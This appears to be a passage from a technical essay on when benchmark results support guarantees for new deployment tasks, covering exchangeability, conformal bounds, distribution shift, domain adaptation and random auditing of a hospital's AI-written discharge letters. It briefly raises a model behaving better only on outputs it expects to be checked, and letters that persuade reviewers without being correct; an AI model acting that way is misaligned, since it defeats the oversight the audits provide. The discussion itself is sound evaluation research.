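In a simulation, the same generator produces the tested tasks and the new ones. The developer of the five suites has no such generator, so its 9% limit for the next task holds only if the discharge letters are exchangeable with the five tested tasks. That depends on how people chose the suites and how the hospital came to have this task, and the scores contain very little information about either.

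### The formal condition

Write $T_1,\dots,T_n$ for the tested tasks and $T_{n+1}$ for the deployment task. They are exchangeable if

$$(T_1,\dots,T_{n+1})\;\overset{d}{=}\;(T_{\sigma(1)},\dots,T_{\sigma(n+1)})$$

for every reordering σ of the numbers 1 to n + 1. The symbol in the middle means that both sides have the same joint distribution. The condition concerns the way people select tasks, not what the tasks contain. If someone writes six tasks on cards, shuffles the cards, tests the first five and deploys on the sixth, the tasks are exchangeable, even if five involve code and one involves letters. If a developer tests the five easiest tasks and deploys on the hardest, they are not exchangeable, even if all six involve code.

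The 9% limit holds if the six risks are exchangeable. The developer has to claim only that the selection of tasks did not make discharge letters more likely to be the difficult one, not that the letters resemble Python bugs.

Lee and colleagues define a hierarchical version that also covers the items within each task. Let $\tilde Z_k=(Z_{k,1},\dots,Z_{k,N_k})$ be the sequence of items from task k. Hierarchical exchangeability requires the whole sequences $\tilde Z_1,\dots,\tilde Z_{n+1}$ to be exchangeable. It also requires that, for a sequence of any given length, shuffling the items inside it leaves the joint distribution unchanged. It does not justify swapping individual items between tasks, such as a contract for a Python bug, so it would be wrong to pool the developer's 5,000 items and treat the next letter as item 5,001.

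### Exchangeable draws and independent draws

De Finetti's theorem explains how exchangeable tasks differ from independent ones. If a sequence of tasks could go on forever and is exchangeable, it behaves as if chance first picked an environment Q and then drew every task independently from Q. When each task is simply a pass or a fail, the probability of any particular sequence of n tasks with k failures is

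$$\int_0^1 \theta^k(1-\theta)^{n-k}\,d\nu(\theta),$$

where θ is the share of failing tasks in the environment and ν is the distribution from which chance picks θ.

For example, suppose a coin toss decides whether the model fails 2% or 40% of the tasks in its environment. The model then has a 21% probability of failing the first task. If it passes the first five tasks, the 2% environment becomes much more likely, and the probability that it fails the sixth drops to 5%. If the tasks were drawn independently from a fixed environment, earlier results would not change that probability.

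The average risk in this example is either 2% or 40%, depending on the coin toss. The 21% figure averages over the toss and describes neither environment. Huszár's note, *Generalisation bounds for exchangeable data*, makes the same point in general terms. Huszár defines the population risk as the limit of the average loss as the amount of data grows. This limit is a constant for independent draws but a random variable for exchangeable ones. He asks whether generalisation bounds still hold when the risk is random, but does not prove any.

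For a fixed model, Hoeffding's margin holds in every environment, so it also holds in whichever one chance picked. The random choice of environment therefore doesn't weaken the guarantee for the hospital if its letters come from the same environment as the suites. It matters if the developer extends the claim to another country or decade, where chance may have picked a different environment. All five suites then count as a single observation of how environments vary.

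De Finetti's theorem can fail for short sequences. If a model fails exactly one of two tasks and the order is random, the two results are exchangeable. But no mixture of independent draws could produce them, since any such mixture would sometimes give two passes or two failures. The limit for the next task still holds, because it uses only the ranks of a finite set of tasks.

Exchangeability can also express ignorance. Someone who has no idea which of six tasks is the hardest might consider every order of difficulty equally probable. The 83% coverage of the 9% limit is then that person's degree of belief, and such limits may not hold in 83% of deployments. A regulator who reviews hundreds of evaluations needs to know how often the limits hold, and therefore how developers select suites.

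### How evaluation suites fail the condition

Designers start with tasks that they can score. *Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, 2025) makes this criticism of RE-Bench, a suite of seven machine-learning assignments meant to show whether models could work as AI researchers. The assignments are modest in size, clearly defined and separate from one another. Models could also submit preliminary solutions and see their scores, which let them try many small variations. Similar filters apply to ARC-AGI-3, a suite of small puzzle games. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), people should be able to finish each game in about 20 minutes, and a game qualified only if at least two of ten testers solved it completely. Deployment tasks, such as writing a hospital's letters, are not filtered this way.

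Developers may also train their models on tasks that resemble the suites. The ARC Prize Foundation believes this has happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, its two earlier suites, in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. A developer could have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning. The foundation's evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, in its reasoning, matched the digits in a puzzle to the colours ARC-AGI uses, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor the colour code. This is good evidence that the model's training data included ARC-AGI material, but it doesn't show how much of the model's score depended on that material. Training on similar puzzles breaks exchangeability even if no test item leaks, because it prepares the model for grid puzzles but not for deployment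 tasks such as discharge letters.

Many test items do leak, because designers publish their suites. Fodor cites a science benchmark on which GPT-4 answered 65% of published physics questions correctly but only 26% of newly generated ones, though some of that gap could come from a difference in difficulty. In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025) deliberately created an extreme case by training a model with only 69 million parameters on the public test sets of nine of the ten tasks in HELM-lite, a Stanford benchmark collection. The model beat the best leaderboard score on all nine and scored under 7% on the tenth. If the ten tasks had been exchangeable for this model, the task left out of training would have had at most a one in ten chance of coming last, but training on the other nine made that almost certain.

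Tasks can also be selected after the results are known. *Benchmark Factory* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that builds coding benchmarks from an organisation's own merged code changes. This seems close to ideal because the items are real work, but the system accepts a benchmark only if models of known strength rank in the expected order, by a margin of five percentage points, with pass rates between 10% and 85%. For one group of developers, two Claude models that should have differed passed 70% and 68% of items. An AI agent then rewrote the search to find larger code changes, which replaced 81 of the 96 items and changed the pass rates to 67% and 59%. For two other groups, the strongest model passed too often, so the agent raised the score needed for a pass.

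These benchmarks rank models, as Shahidi and colleagues intended. On freshly drawn items, GPT-5.5 scored 65.8% and GPT-5.4 scored 60.5%, although neither was among the models whose expected order decided which benchmarks to accept. GPT-5.5 also graded the answers, which could have favoured it. The 65.8% figure should not be taken as the share of ordinary code changes that GPT-5.5 gets right, because the acceptance rule influenced it.

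Deployment tasks also change after the evaluation, so even a perfectly representative sample of January's tasks may not represent later ones. Users who find that a model writes good letters may start to use it for more complicated patients, and a new records system can change what a good letter has to contain.

These problems bias the results in different directions, so the developer can't correct for them by adding a fixed safety margin to its scores. Familiar and easily graded tasks make a model look safer than it is in deployment, whereas retiring suites that every model passes makes it look less safe.

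### From ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-3

One of the largest recent drops in score between related tasks occurred across the ARC-AGI suites. The ARC Prize Foundation verified a score of 98% on ARC-AGI-1 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. People can solve every game in ARC-AGI-3, which launched in March 2026, but the same model scored 0.37% on it according to the first version of the foundation's paper, or 0.40% according to the April revision.

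Much of this drop comes from changes in format and scoring. ARC-AGI-1 shows the solver worked examples and asks for one output grid. In ARC-AGI-3, a player moves through the levels of a game without instructions and has to work out the goal. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls this the series' first major change of format since 2019. The score also rewards efficiency. For each completed level, the foundation divides the human baseline's action count by the model's and squares the result. Later levels get more weight. Under the published formula for five levels, a model that finished only the first level of every game, using four times as many actions as the human baseline, would score 0.42%. A score of 0.4% is therefore very poor, but it isn't a success rate comparable to 98%.

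*DiG-bench* (2026) tested how much the visual format matters by rebuilding five public ARC-AGI-3 games as text games with short strings instead of grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level of all five. However, the public games are easier than the private ones used for the official scores, and clearing a level is easier than clearing it efficiently. The ARC Prize Foundation doubts that format is the obstacle. It reports that Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game rose from 0% to 97.1% with a *harness*, a program around the model. Researchers had designed this harness with some of the public games in mind. On another game, the model scored 0% with and without it.

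Scores also fall when the format stays the same. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that scores dropped from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2, from 96.0% to 84.6% for Gemini 3 Deep Think and from 93.0% to 68.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2, according to Google's chief executive, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. In *PotARCin* (2026), the same model at a low reasoning setting produced the right output grid for 89.1% of ARC-AGI-1's training puzzles but only 45.0% of the puzzles in another set, P-ARC.

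A rank test could not refute exchangeability with ARC-AGI-3 alone, because with two earlier suites, a new exchangeable task would be the worst of the three a third of the time. The stated design of the benchmark is stronger evidence against exchangeability. *ARC Prize 2025* describes every version as "easy for humans, hard for AI", and the designers of ARC-AGI-3 knew how models had done on the earlier suites. They were looking for tasks that models could not do. Few deployment tasks are chosen that way, so the drop from 98% to under 1% is a poor estimate of what the hospital should expect. The drop does show that a nearly perfect score on one kind of puzzle can coexist with a nearly complete failure on another that people find manageable.

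The models that scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 were available in March 2026 and played without a harness. The ARC Prize Foundation lists results from specially built harnesses on a separate leaderboard and does not normally verify them. A deployment guarantee based on ARC-AGI-3 would have to specify the harness as well as the model.

### Predicting one benchmark from others

Other evidence makes tasks look much more alike. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) collected 2,604 published scores of 84 models on 133 benchmarks and found that two numbers per model account for most of the variation. The first number measures general capability, and 131 of the 133 benchmarks correlate positively with it. The second separates models that are relatively stronger at, for example, coding and long documents from those that are relatively stronger at web search and competition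 maths.

BenchPress predicts a model's missing score on a benchmark by adding an overall level, adjustments for the model and the benchmark, and a correction based on two factors. With half of a model's scores hidden, its median error was 4.6 percentage points. A second test imitated the release of a new model by using only data from before its release date, plus five of the new model's scores. The median error was 4.83 points across 27 models, though this figure counts the five known scores as errors of zero. If two models' true scores on a benchmark differed by at least five points, BenchPress put them in the right order 92.1% of the time.

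The developer also has five scores, but BenchPress could not use them to predict the hospital's score. It can fill in a missing score only for a benchmark on which other models have scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos kept only benchmarks with results from at least eight models. Predictions became less accurate when they removed most of those results, or when they removed other benchmarks whose scores closely tracked the target. No model has a score for discharge letters, so BenchPress has no data for estimating how hard the task is.

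Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025), in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, studied a problem closer to the developer's. They gave a language model a description of a benchmark, without its name or any results, and asked it to predict how GPT-4 or GPT-4o had scored. On 1,523 results from 2025, GPT-5's predictions were off by an average of 14.8 points, compared with 23.0 points for guessing the overall average every time. The descriptions therefore contain useful information, but the error is far too large for a hospital that can tolerate a failure rate of 2%, and even a median error of 4.6 points would be too large.

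The strong correlations between benchmarks hold across models and do not make tasks exchangeable. Suppose three models have risks of 1%, 2% and 3% on contracts and 20%, 40% and 60% on discharge letters. The correlation is perfect, and someone who knew the pattern could predict a fourth model's risk on letters from its risk on contracts. But letters are harder for every model, so a risk limit based on contracts would always be too low for letters. Conversely, if each model's risks were assigned to tasks at random, the tasks would be exchangeable, but a model's score on one task would not help predict which other tasks it would do badly on.

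Prediction across benchmarks instead relies on models being similar to each other. If 19 earlier models had run on both the suites and the discharge letters, and the new model were exchangeable with them, the largest of their prediction errors would bound the new model's error with 95% coverage. The developer would then need an assumption about the models rather than about how the tasks relate to each other, but that assumption can fail too. Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted the newest third of their models less accurately from the oldest third than from the middle third. Hasan and colleagues' small model would not fit the pattern of earlier models at all, since its nine excellent scores would wrongly suggest an excellent tenth.

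### Can anyone test for exchangeability?

An evaluator can test exchangeability by comparing the risks of the evaluation and deployment tasks. If five evaluation tasks and five deployment tasks are exchangeable, all 252 ways of dividing the ten tasks into these two groups are equally likely. The chance that the deployment tasks have the five highest risks is therefore 1 in 252, or 0.4%. An evaluator who observed this would have strong evidence against exchangeability.

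With a single deployment task, the p-value can't be below 1/6, because if all six tasks are exchangeable, the letters have a 1/6 chance of being the worst. No result could therefore reject exchangeability at the usual 5% level. Two deployment tasks would be just enough, since the p-value would be 1/21, or 4.8%, if the model did worse on both than on all five suites. But the evaluator can run this test only after measuring the model on the deployment tasks, so it can't be used for tasks that are still untested.

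Passing the test is weak evidence of exchangeability when there are so few tasks. Suppose 80% of deployment tasks are like the evaluation tasks and the model nearly always fails on the other 20%. A sample of five deployment tasks has a 33% chance of including none of that 20%. Even if it includes one, the rank test uses only the fact that the worst of the ten tasks is a deployment task, which happens half the time under exchangeability. The ranks are the same whether the risk on that task is 10% or 90%.

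An evaluator could gain statistical power by comparing thousands of items instead of a few tasks. For example, a program could almost certainly distinguish benchmark prompts from customers' prompts by length and vocabulary, because real prompts contain typing errors and references to earlier conversations. But this would not show whether those differences affect the model's failure rate. The comparison would also miss rare kinds of prompts that cause most of the failures. And no test on today's tasks can rule out that the tasks will change next year.

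### Making tasks exchangeable by lottery

Evaluators don't need to test for exchangeability if they choose the evaluation tasks at random from the deployment tasks. Suppose the developer lists forty tasks for which customers will use the model, freezes the model, and lets someone else draw five of them by lottery. The five tested tasks are then exchangeable with the other 35, however strange or uneven the list is. The task environment is the list, with equal weight on each task, and the probability in the guarantee comes from the lottery.

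Even when a lottery picks the tasks, five tasks support only a weak guarantee. If the model passes all five, the developer can say with 95% confidence that it fails at most 17 of the forty. If it passes twenty randomly drawn tasks, the limit falls to four. The developer also has to report every task drawn, because replacing one that is hard to grade brings back the selection that the lottery removed. A cautious evaluator could count such tasks as failures, which raises the limit but keeps it valid.

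Sampling from deployment traffic can give a much tighter bound for some claims. If the developer draws 1,000 requests at random from last month's traffic and runs the model on them, each request is an independent draw from the whole mixture of customers' tasks. Hoeffding's margin for the average failure rate is then 3.9 percentage points, compared with 55 for five suites of 1,000 items. Adding items narrows the margin here because they no longer come from just five tasks. But this is an average over requests, and a customer who sends one request in a thousand contributes about one item to the sample, so the average could be excellent while the model fails that customer every time. For a claim about most customers, the evaluator has to draw customers at random and test the model on each one's work. Covering 95% of customers with 95% confidence would take 59 clean results.

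Shahidi and colleagues' merged code changes would suit this approach. A team could keep its curated benchmark for ranking models and set aside a random sample of all changes, including trivial ones, to estimate how often a model gets ordinary work right.

### Auditing outputs at random

Random selection can also continue during deployment. Suppose the hospital uses the model for 100,000 letters a year. After the model writes each letter, the hospital selects it with a probability of 1% for a full check by a doctor. The checked letters are a random sample of all the letters, so the hospital can use their failure rate to bound the rate among the unchecked ones. If the doctors find ten failures in 1,000 checked letters, the hospital can say with 95% confidence that the overall failure rate is at most about 1.7%.

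This guarantee does not depend on the training data. The developer may have trained the model on leaked evaluation suites, on nothing resembling a discharge letter, or on data that nobody can inspect. Relevant training makes the letters more likely to be good, but the estimate is valid if the checked and unchecked letters come from the same distribution. The lottery ensures that they do.

Mathematically, this audit is an ordinary validation set. The lottery splits the deployment outputs into a sample with known answers and a remainder without them, and the standard bound for independent draws applies to the split. But a conventional validation set comes from data that the developer collected before deployment, so someone has to assume that deployment will resemble it, whereas an audit samples from deployment itself. The model also can't selectively behave better on the checked letters, because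 the lottery takes place only after the model has written them.

Checking outputs after the model has produced them may also take less work. The doctor could read the model's letter and its reasons for each statement, then judge whether those reasons are sound, instead of writing the correct letter from scratch. But the audit then measures how often letters convince the doctor, which matches how often they are right only if the doctor reliably notices errors that come with persuasive reasons. For tasks that experts find hard to judge, this assumption may be a worse problem than exchangeability.

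An audit also finds errors only after the letters have been sent. At a failure rate of 1%, patients will already have received about 990 faulty letters among the 99,000 that nobody checked. The guarantee covers the average failure rate, so it can miss rare disasters. If one letter in 10,000 contains a fatal error, 1,000 checks have a 90% chance of finding none, while the unchecked letters contain about ten. The hospital could hold back every letter until a doctor has approved it, but it would then be relying on the doctors more than on a statistical guarantee.

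Catalogues and audits also go out of date. A lottery makes the tested tasks exchangeable only with the others on the list, which leaves out tasks that customers think of later. A continuing audit adds new letters to its sample, but the hospital has to decide how far back to look. A full year provides 1,000 checked letters, many from before the latest change in patients or software. The most recent month provides only about 83, and even if all of them pass, the 95% limit on the failure rate is 3.5%. To use the older letters too, the hospital would need a limit on how much its task has changed since those letters were written.

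## What can be guaranteed when the tasks are similar but not exchangeable?

A developer whose suites only resemble its customers' work, like the hospital with its older letters, needs a limit on the distance between the evaluation environment and the deployment environment. With such a limit, most of the earlier guarantees still hold in a weaker form. This section covers changes that nobody chose to make the model fail, such as a new records system or a different mix of customers.

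### Adding the total variation distance

Let Q be the evaluation environment, Q′ the deployment environment, and d the total variation distance between them. By definition, no event differs in probability by more than d between the two. "The next task has a risk above s" is an event for every number s, and for a risk between 0 and 1 the average is the integral of these probabilities. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q'}[R]-\mathbb{E}_{Q}[R]=\int_0^1\big[Q'(R>s)-Q(R>s)\big]\,ds\;\le\; d .$$

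Coverage depends on the probability of a single event, that the next task has a risk above the limit u. Once the evaluation is over, u is fixed, so this event is at most d more probable under Q′ than under Q. This holds for every possible evaluation, so it also holds on average over evaluations. A method with coverage 1 − α under Q therefore has coverage of at least 1 − α − d under Q′, as long as the deployment task is drawn independently of the tested ones.

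At a distance of 0.1, 95% coverage falls to 85%, so the limit may fail 15% of the time instead of 5%. For the developer's five suites, the upper limit on average risk rises from 59% to 69%, and the coverage of the 9% limit for the next task falls from 83% to 73%. The hierarchical method of Lee and colleagues also loses 10 percentage points of coverage for a single letter, falling from 80% to 70%.

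This correction is the best possible when only d is known. Suppose Q′ moves 10% of the probability from tasks whose failure rate is within the limit to tasks on which the model always fails. Coverage then falls by exactly ten points. For the same reason, when d is 0.1, no evaluation, however large, can guarantee more than 90% coverage for a limit below 100%. When d is 0.03, an evaluator can still guarantee 95% coverage by aiming for 98%, but this takes 49 tasks instead of 19.

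The correction is also useless when the environments have no tasks in common. If the developer's environment contains only office work and the hospital's only clinical work, d is 1, even though the model's risks might be distributed almost identically in both. Since the proof uses only the tasks' risks, the developer could replace d with the distance between the two distributions of risk, which is never larger and may be much smaller. But the developer would then have to know something about the model's risks on clinical work.

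### Giving more weight to similar results

A single distance treats all past results alike, but a hospital would trust last week's letters more than last January's. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, let the evaluator give each past result i a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, which must be fixed in advance. The new, unseen result gets a weight of 1 and an infinitely bad score. After dividing all weights by their total, the evaluator finds the limit in the same way as in hierarchical conformal prediction, and

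$$\text{coverage}\;\ge\;1-\alpha-\frac{\sum_i w_i\, d_{\mathrm{TV}}(Z,Z^{i})}{1+\sum_i w_i}.$$

Here Z is the whole sequence of results, including the new one, and $Z^i$ is the same sequence with the new result and result i swapped. The distance is zero if the swap leaves the sequence's distribution unchanged. This is true for every i when the results are exchangeable, so in that case the weights cause no loss of coverage.

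For independent results, let $d_i$ be the distance between the distribution of result i and that of the new result. The swap affects two positions, so the distance between the sequences is at most $1-(1-d_i)^2$, which is slightly less than $2d_i$. This makes the bound looser than the simple correction when all evaluation tasks come from one environment. With 19 tasks at a distance of 0.1, the bound guarantees 77% coverage, while the simple correction guarantees 85%. But the bound allows every result to come from a different distribution.

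The hospital's 1,000 checked letters are such a case. For results that are simply pass or fail, the distance between two letters is the difference in their probabilities of failure. Suppose the hospital knows that this probability moves by at most 0.01 percentage points from one checked letter to the next, or ten points over the year. Suppose also that all the checked letters passed and that their results are independent. The hospital can then predict that the next letter will pass, with the following coverage:

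| Letters used | Weight on the unseen letter | Coverage lost to drift | Guaranteed coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000, equally | 0.1% | 10 points | 90% |
| All 1,000, each with 1% less weight than the next | 1% | 2 points | 97% |
| Latest 99, equally | 1% | 1 point | 98% |

Keeping 99 letters and discarding the other nine tenths of the data gives the best guarantee at this rate of drift. For the gradual weights, Barber and colleagues show that the loss is at most 2ε/(1 − r) if the distance grows by at most ε per step and each weight is a fixed fraction r of the next.

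Weights also help on real data. Barber and colleagues predicted electricity transfers between two Australian states from 1996 to 1999, with a target coverage of 90%. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 85.2% of the outcomes, and the version with 1% less weight per step back in time covered 89.0%. After they shuffled the data to make it exchangeable, the ordinary method covered 89.9%, so the shortfall came from drift.

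A series of results can be far from exchangeable and still lose little coverage. In one example, the probability of an outcome alternates between 51% and 49%. Anyone with a long enough series would notice the pattern, but swapping two results is almost undetectable, and coverage falls by at most four points.

Weights help much less with five suites, because the developer has few to discard. Suppose the suites for contracts and customer complaints are at a distance of 0.05 from the discharge letters, and the other three are at 0.5. With equal weights, the developer can state its limit of 9% with only 43% coverage. If it drops the three distant suites, the limit becomes 5%, the higher of the two remaining risks. Coverage rises to 60%, but it cannot exceed 67% with two suites, because one third of the weight now belongs to the unseen task.

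It is also unclear what would make a figure like 0.05 true for a suite the developer picked deliberately. The distances are between the distributions that tasks are drawn from. If two tasks are known rather than drawn at random, and their risks differ, the distance between those risks is 1. Barber and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is meaningless if the distances are large, and that without further assumptions no method can guarantee coverage for a test case unlike any past data.

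### Tasks that depend on one another, and tasks that drift

Pentina and Lampert (2015), in *Lifelong Learning with Non-i.i.d. Tasks*, extend their earlier PAC-Bayesian bound for meta-learning to tasks that come from one environment but are not all independent. Their example is predicting the outcomes of chess games, where each game is a task and games that share a player are related.

The bound uses a graph with a line between every two tasks that are not independent. The evaluator divides the tasks into groups so that no line runs inside a group, if necessary splitting a task's weight among several groups. The total weight of the groups, called the *chromatic weight* χ, measures the dependence. It is 1 for independent tasks and n if every task depends on every other. The environment part of the bound is

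$$\sqrt{\frac{\chi}{n}}\,\Big(\mathrm{KL}+\ln\frac{2k}{\delta}+\frac18\Big),$$

where k is the number of groups and KL is the divergence between the learner's distributions over priors before and after seeing the data.

For example, a developer might collect 20 tasks from four clients, five from each, where tasks from the same client are related. Five groups, each with one task from every client, are enough to separate the related tasks, so χ is 5 and the 20 tasks count as n/χ = 4, the number of clients. The graph records only whether tasks are related, so slight dependence lowers this count as much as complete dependence. With 95% confidence and no divergence, the environment part is 2.7, and it stays above 1 until the developer has 30 clients. If the developer suspects that all five of its suites are related because one team chose them, the suites count as a single task.

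Pentina and Lampert consider procedures that use data from the previous task to solve the current one when the environment changes over time. In their toy example, a line must separate points in a plane, and the whole plane rotates by 30 degrees from each task to the next. No fixed line works for long, but a procedure that rotates the previous task's points by 30 degrees and adds them to the current task's points works equally well at every step.

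That regularity is what they assume. The environment may change, but a procedure's expected performance, given the earlier history, must be the same at every step, including the next one. This would suit a hospital that retrains its model every month on the latest two months of letters, provided that each month's changes are about as disruptive as the last. The assumption would fail in the month when the hospital replaced its records system. (The data requirements are considerable too. With 95% confidence, the environment part of this bound stays above 1 until there are 19 tasks.)

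### Separate environments for training and deployment

Other meta-learning bounds allow training and deployment tasks to come from different environments and include a term for the difference. *Transfer Meta-Learning* (Jose, Simeone and Durisi, 2020) gives the example of a health app trained on tasks from one population and used by another. Some training tasks may also come from the users' population, and the learner can weight the two groups differently. The paper's bound on the average gap between training loss and loss on new tasks measures the shift by the KL divergence between the two environments' data distributions. Its PAC-Bayesian bound uses the log-likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the tasks are in each environment.

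Requiring a small KL divergence is stricter than requiring a small total variation distance. In the earlier shift from 50% to 10% coding, the distance is 0.4 and the divergence of the old environment from the new one is 0.51. If the new environment contains no coding, the distance rises only to 0.5, but the divergence becomes infinite.

Liu (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, extends these bounds to agents that act over many steps and learn from rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step and a discount factor γ, which makes later rewards count less, the part of the bound due to the shift is

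$$\frac{\sqrt{2\,D(P\,\|\,P')}}{1-\gamma},$$

where D is the KL divergence of the training environment P from the deployment environment P′. More tasks reduce the other parts of the bound but leave this one unchanged. Liu splits D into differences in where the agent starts, how its actions change the world, and what rewards it receives. The last two count once for every step. For an agent that takes 100 steps, a divergence of only 0.001 per step can therefore add up to 0.1, and the shift term is then 45% of the largest possible total reward. (A standard inequality between KL divergence and total variation distance would halve this.) Like other information-theoretic bounds, Liu's limits only the average gap.

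Because D can be infinite, Liu also derives a bound for deployment on a narrow part of a broad training environment. Adding training tasks that have little to do with that part may loosen the bound. For example, a developer can't make up for a shift towards clinical work by adding coding tasks.

### Smoothness and covering

All these measures compare probability distributions. A developer could instead compare tasks directly. Suppose every task has a description x, a list of numbers such as the length of the documents and the amount of medical knowledge required, and that risk is *Lipschitz continuous* in the description:

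$$|R(x)-R(x')|\;\le\;L\,\|x-x'\| .$$

The model's risk on a tested task then bounds its risk on nearby tasks. If its risk on the tested task is 3% and L is 1, its risk on any task within a distance of 0.1 is at most 13%. This guarantee holds however the tasks are chosen and does not require a task environment.

The number of tested tasks needed to certify all possible tasks can grow exponentially with the number of description features, k. In this example, each feature is scaled to run from 0 to 1, and the distance between two tasks is their largest difference in any one feature. With L = 1 and a tolerance of 0.1, each tested task certifies a cube with sides of 0.2. Five such cubes fit along each edge of the unit cube, so covering it takes $5^k$ tasks, or 25 for two features and 3,125 for five. No arrangement needs fewer, because the small cubes' total volume must be at least that of the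 unit cube. If L is 2, two features require 100 tasks and five require 100,000.

With two features, the five suites could at best achieve a tolerance of 0.25, so the limit for an arbitrary task might be 34%. With three or more features, the tolerance is 0.5, no better than with a single task in the centre. At a tolerance below 0.5, each suite would cover a cube with sides shorter than 1, which can contain only one corner of the unit cube because the corners are at a distance of 1 from each other. Five suites would therefore cover at most five corners, and there are eight with three features and more with each added feature.

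A developer could instead use the model only near tested tasks. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes agents that ask a human mentor for help in unfamiliar situations. It proves, under a similar assumption, that they can perform nearly as well as the mentor while asking less and less often. The proof needs exact distances between situations, a requirement Plaut calls unrealistic. Without further learning, an agent certified by five tasks at a tolerance of 0.1 could work alone in at most 20% of the task space if tasks have two features, and at most 0.16% if they have five.

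Test results can show that a proposed L is too small, but never that it is large enough. If two tasks 0.4 apart have risks of 1% and 3%, L must be at least 0.05. But the risk could still rise to 100% and fall again between them, which would require a much larger L.

Whether a reasonable L exists also depends on the description. In Plaut's example, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray probably carry similar risks of cancer. But if the risk jumped at 3 mm, a description by size alone would put two very different cases next to each other. A better description would separate them, but writing it requires knowing about the jump.

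### Descriptions from measured demands

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tried to produce general-purpose descriptions of this kind in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They wrote 18 rubrics for what an item demands. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, five cover fields of knowledge, and the other two cover *atypicality* (how unusual the item is) and *volume* (how much work it contains). A language model rates each item from 0 to 5 or more on every rubric. They rated 16,108 items from 63 tasks this way and ran 15 language models on them.

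Each model then gets an ability level on each of the same scales. In their illustration with four scales, a model with abilities (1, 2, 4, 2) should fail an item with demands (0, 4, 1, 0), because the second demand, 4, exceeds its ability of 2. For predictions, they recommend training a separate program, an *assessor*, on the model's past results and the items' demand levels.

The volume scale shows why such descriptions could matter to the hospital. Ten easy sums take no more mathematical skill than one, but a model is more likely to get at least one of the ten wrong. A discharge letter may contain 20 facts, each easy to copy. If a model gets each fact right 99% of the time, independently of the others, about 18% of its letters will contain an error. Suites with short answers would not reveal this, but a description that included volume would at least show that the letters differ from the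 tasks in those suites.

On new tasks and new benchmarks, the assessors predicted success on individual items better than predictors that used text embeddings or a fine-tuned language model, and Zhou and colleagues report that the advantage was greatest there. This is good evidence that demand levels contain information that carries over between tasks. It doesn't give a value for L, though, because a predictor can be more accurate than others on average and still be badly wrong about a particular task.

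Covering 18 scales at a tolerance of 0.1 would take nearly four trillion tasks. Real tasks fill only part of that space because many demands rise together, but no one knows how large that part is. The ratings are also coarse. *Scales++* (2025), which uses 16 of the scales to select small subsets of benchmarks, relies on GPT-4o for whole-number ratings from 0 to 5. One level is a fifth of the range, so with L = 1, an error of one level on one scale could change the certified risk by 20 percentage points.

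A developer would need far fewer tests if they could assume that a model's risk never falls when a demand rises. Low risk on a task with level 3 on every scale would then guarantee low risk on every task with lower demands. The comparison of abilities with demands suggests something like this assumption. But Zhou and colleagues observe that language models may solve very hard university mathematics and still struggle with basic arithmetic. Either risk does not always rise with difficulty, or the right description of difficulty differs from the human one, and the developer would have to know which.

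### The term that unlabelled data cannot reveal

A developer may be able to get examples of the hospital's work without correct answers, such as patient records without approved letters. The theory of *domain adaptation* covers how much such unlabelled data can help. Its best-known bound comes from *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains* (Ben-David et al., 2010).

The bound is easiest to state for yes-or-no decisions, for example whether a patient needs a follow-up appointment. Let S be the evaluation task, T the hospital's task, and $\mathcal H$ a class of models that includes the developer's model h. Then

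$$R_T(h)\;\le\;R_S(h)+D+\lambda,\qquad \lambda=\min_{g\in\mathcal H}\big[R_S(g)+R_T(g)\big].$$

D is the largest amount by which the rate of disagreement between any two models in the class differs between S and T. The proof uses the model h* with the lowest combined error on the two tasks. If h is wrong about one of the hospital's patients, then either h* is wrong too or the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement at the hospital is at most D more than on the evaluation task. They can disagree on the evaluation task only if one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement on that task is at most the sum of their error rates. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

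The developer can measure $R_S(h)$ on its suite. It can also estimate D by comparing models' answers on unlabelled cases, at least if the class is simple enough. Jose and colleagues mention this as an advantage of such distances. But λ includes the risk of h* at the hospital, which nobody can calculate without correct answers from there.

Suppose two hospitals have identical patients, but their guidelines give opposite answers for 30% of them. A model that is perfect at one hospital has a risk of 30% at the other. D is zero because the unlabelled data are the same, and λ is at least 0.3 because every model is wrong at one hospital or the other for those 30% of patients.

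Assuming that each case has the same correct answer everywhere, which is known as *covariate shift*, doesn't remove the need for λ. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, also published by Ben-David and colleagues in 2010, shows that even with covariate shift and a small distance between the unlabelled data, a learner can fail if no single model in the class does well on both tasks. Suppose the evaluation contains only patients with odd record numbers, all of whom need an appointment, and the hospital has only patients with even numbers, none of whom do. If no model in the class uses record numbers and the patients are otherwise alike, D is zero. Covariate shift holds because each patient has one correct answer, yet a model that is perfect in the evaluation is wrong about every patient at the hospital. The paper also proves that a small λ doesn't suffice if the unlabelled data are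 too different.

### Where could the missing number come from?

Each of these guarantees replaces exchangeability with a number or condition that the developer has to supply. The developer can't get it from five evaluation tasks, because those tasks contain no information about deployment and are compatible with any total variation distance, from 0 to 1, between the evaluation and deployment distributions.

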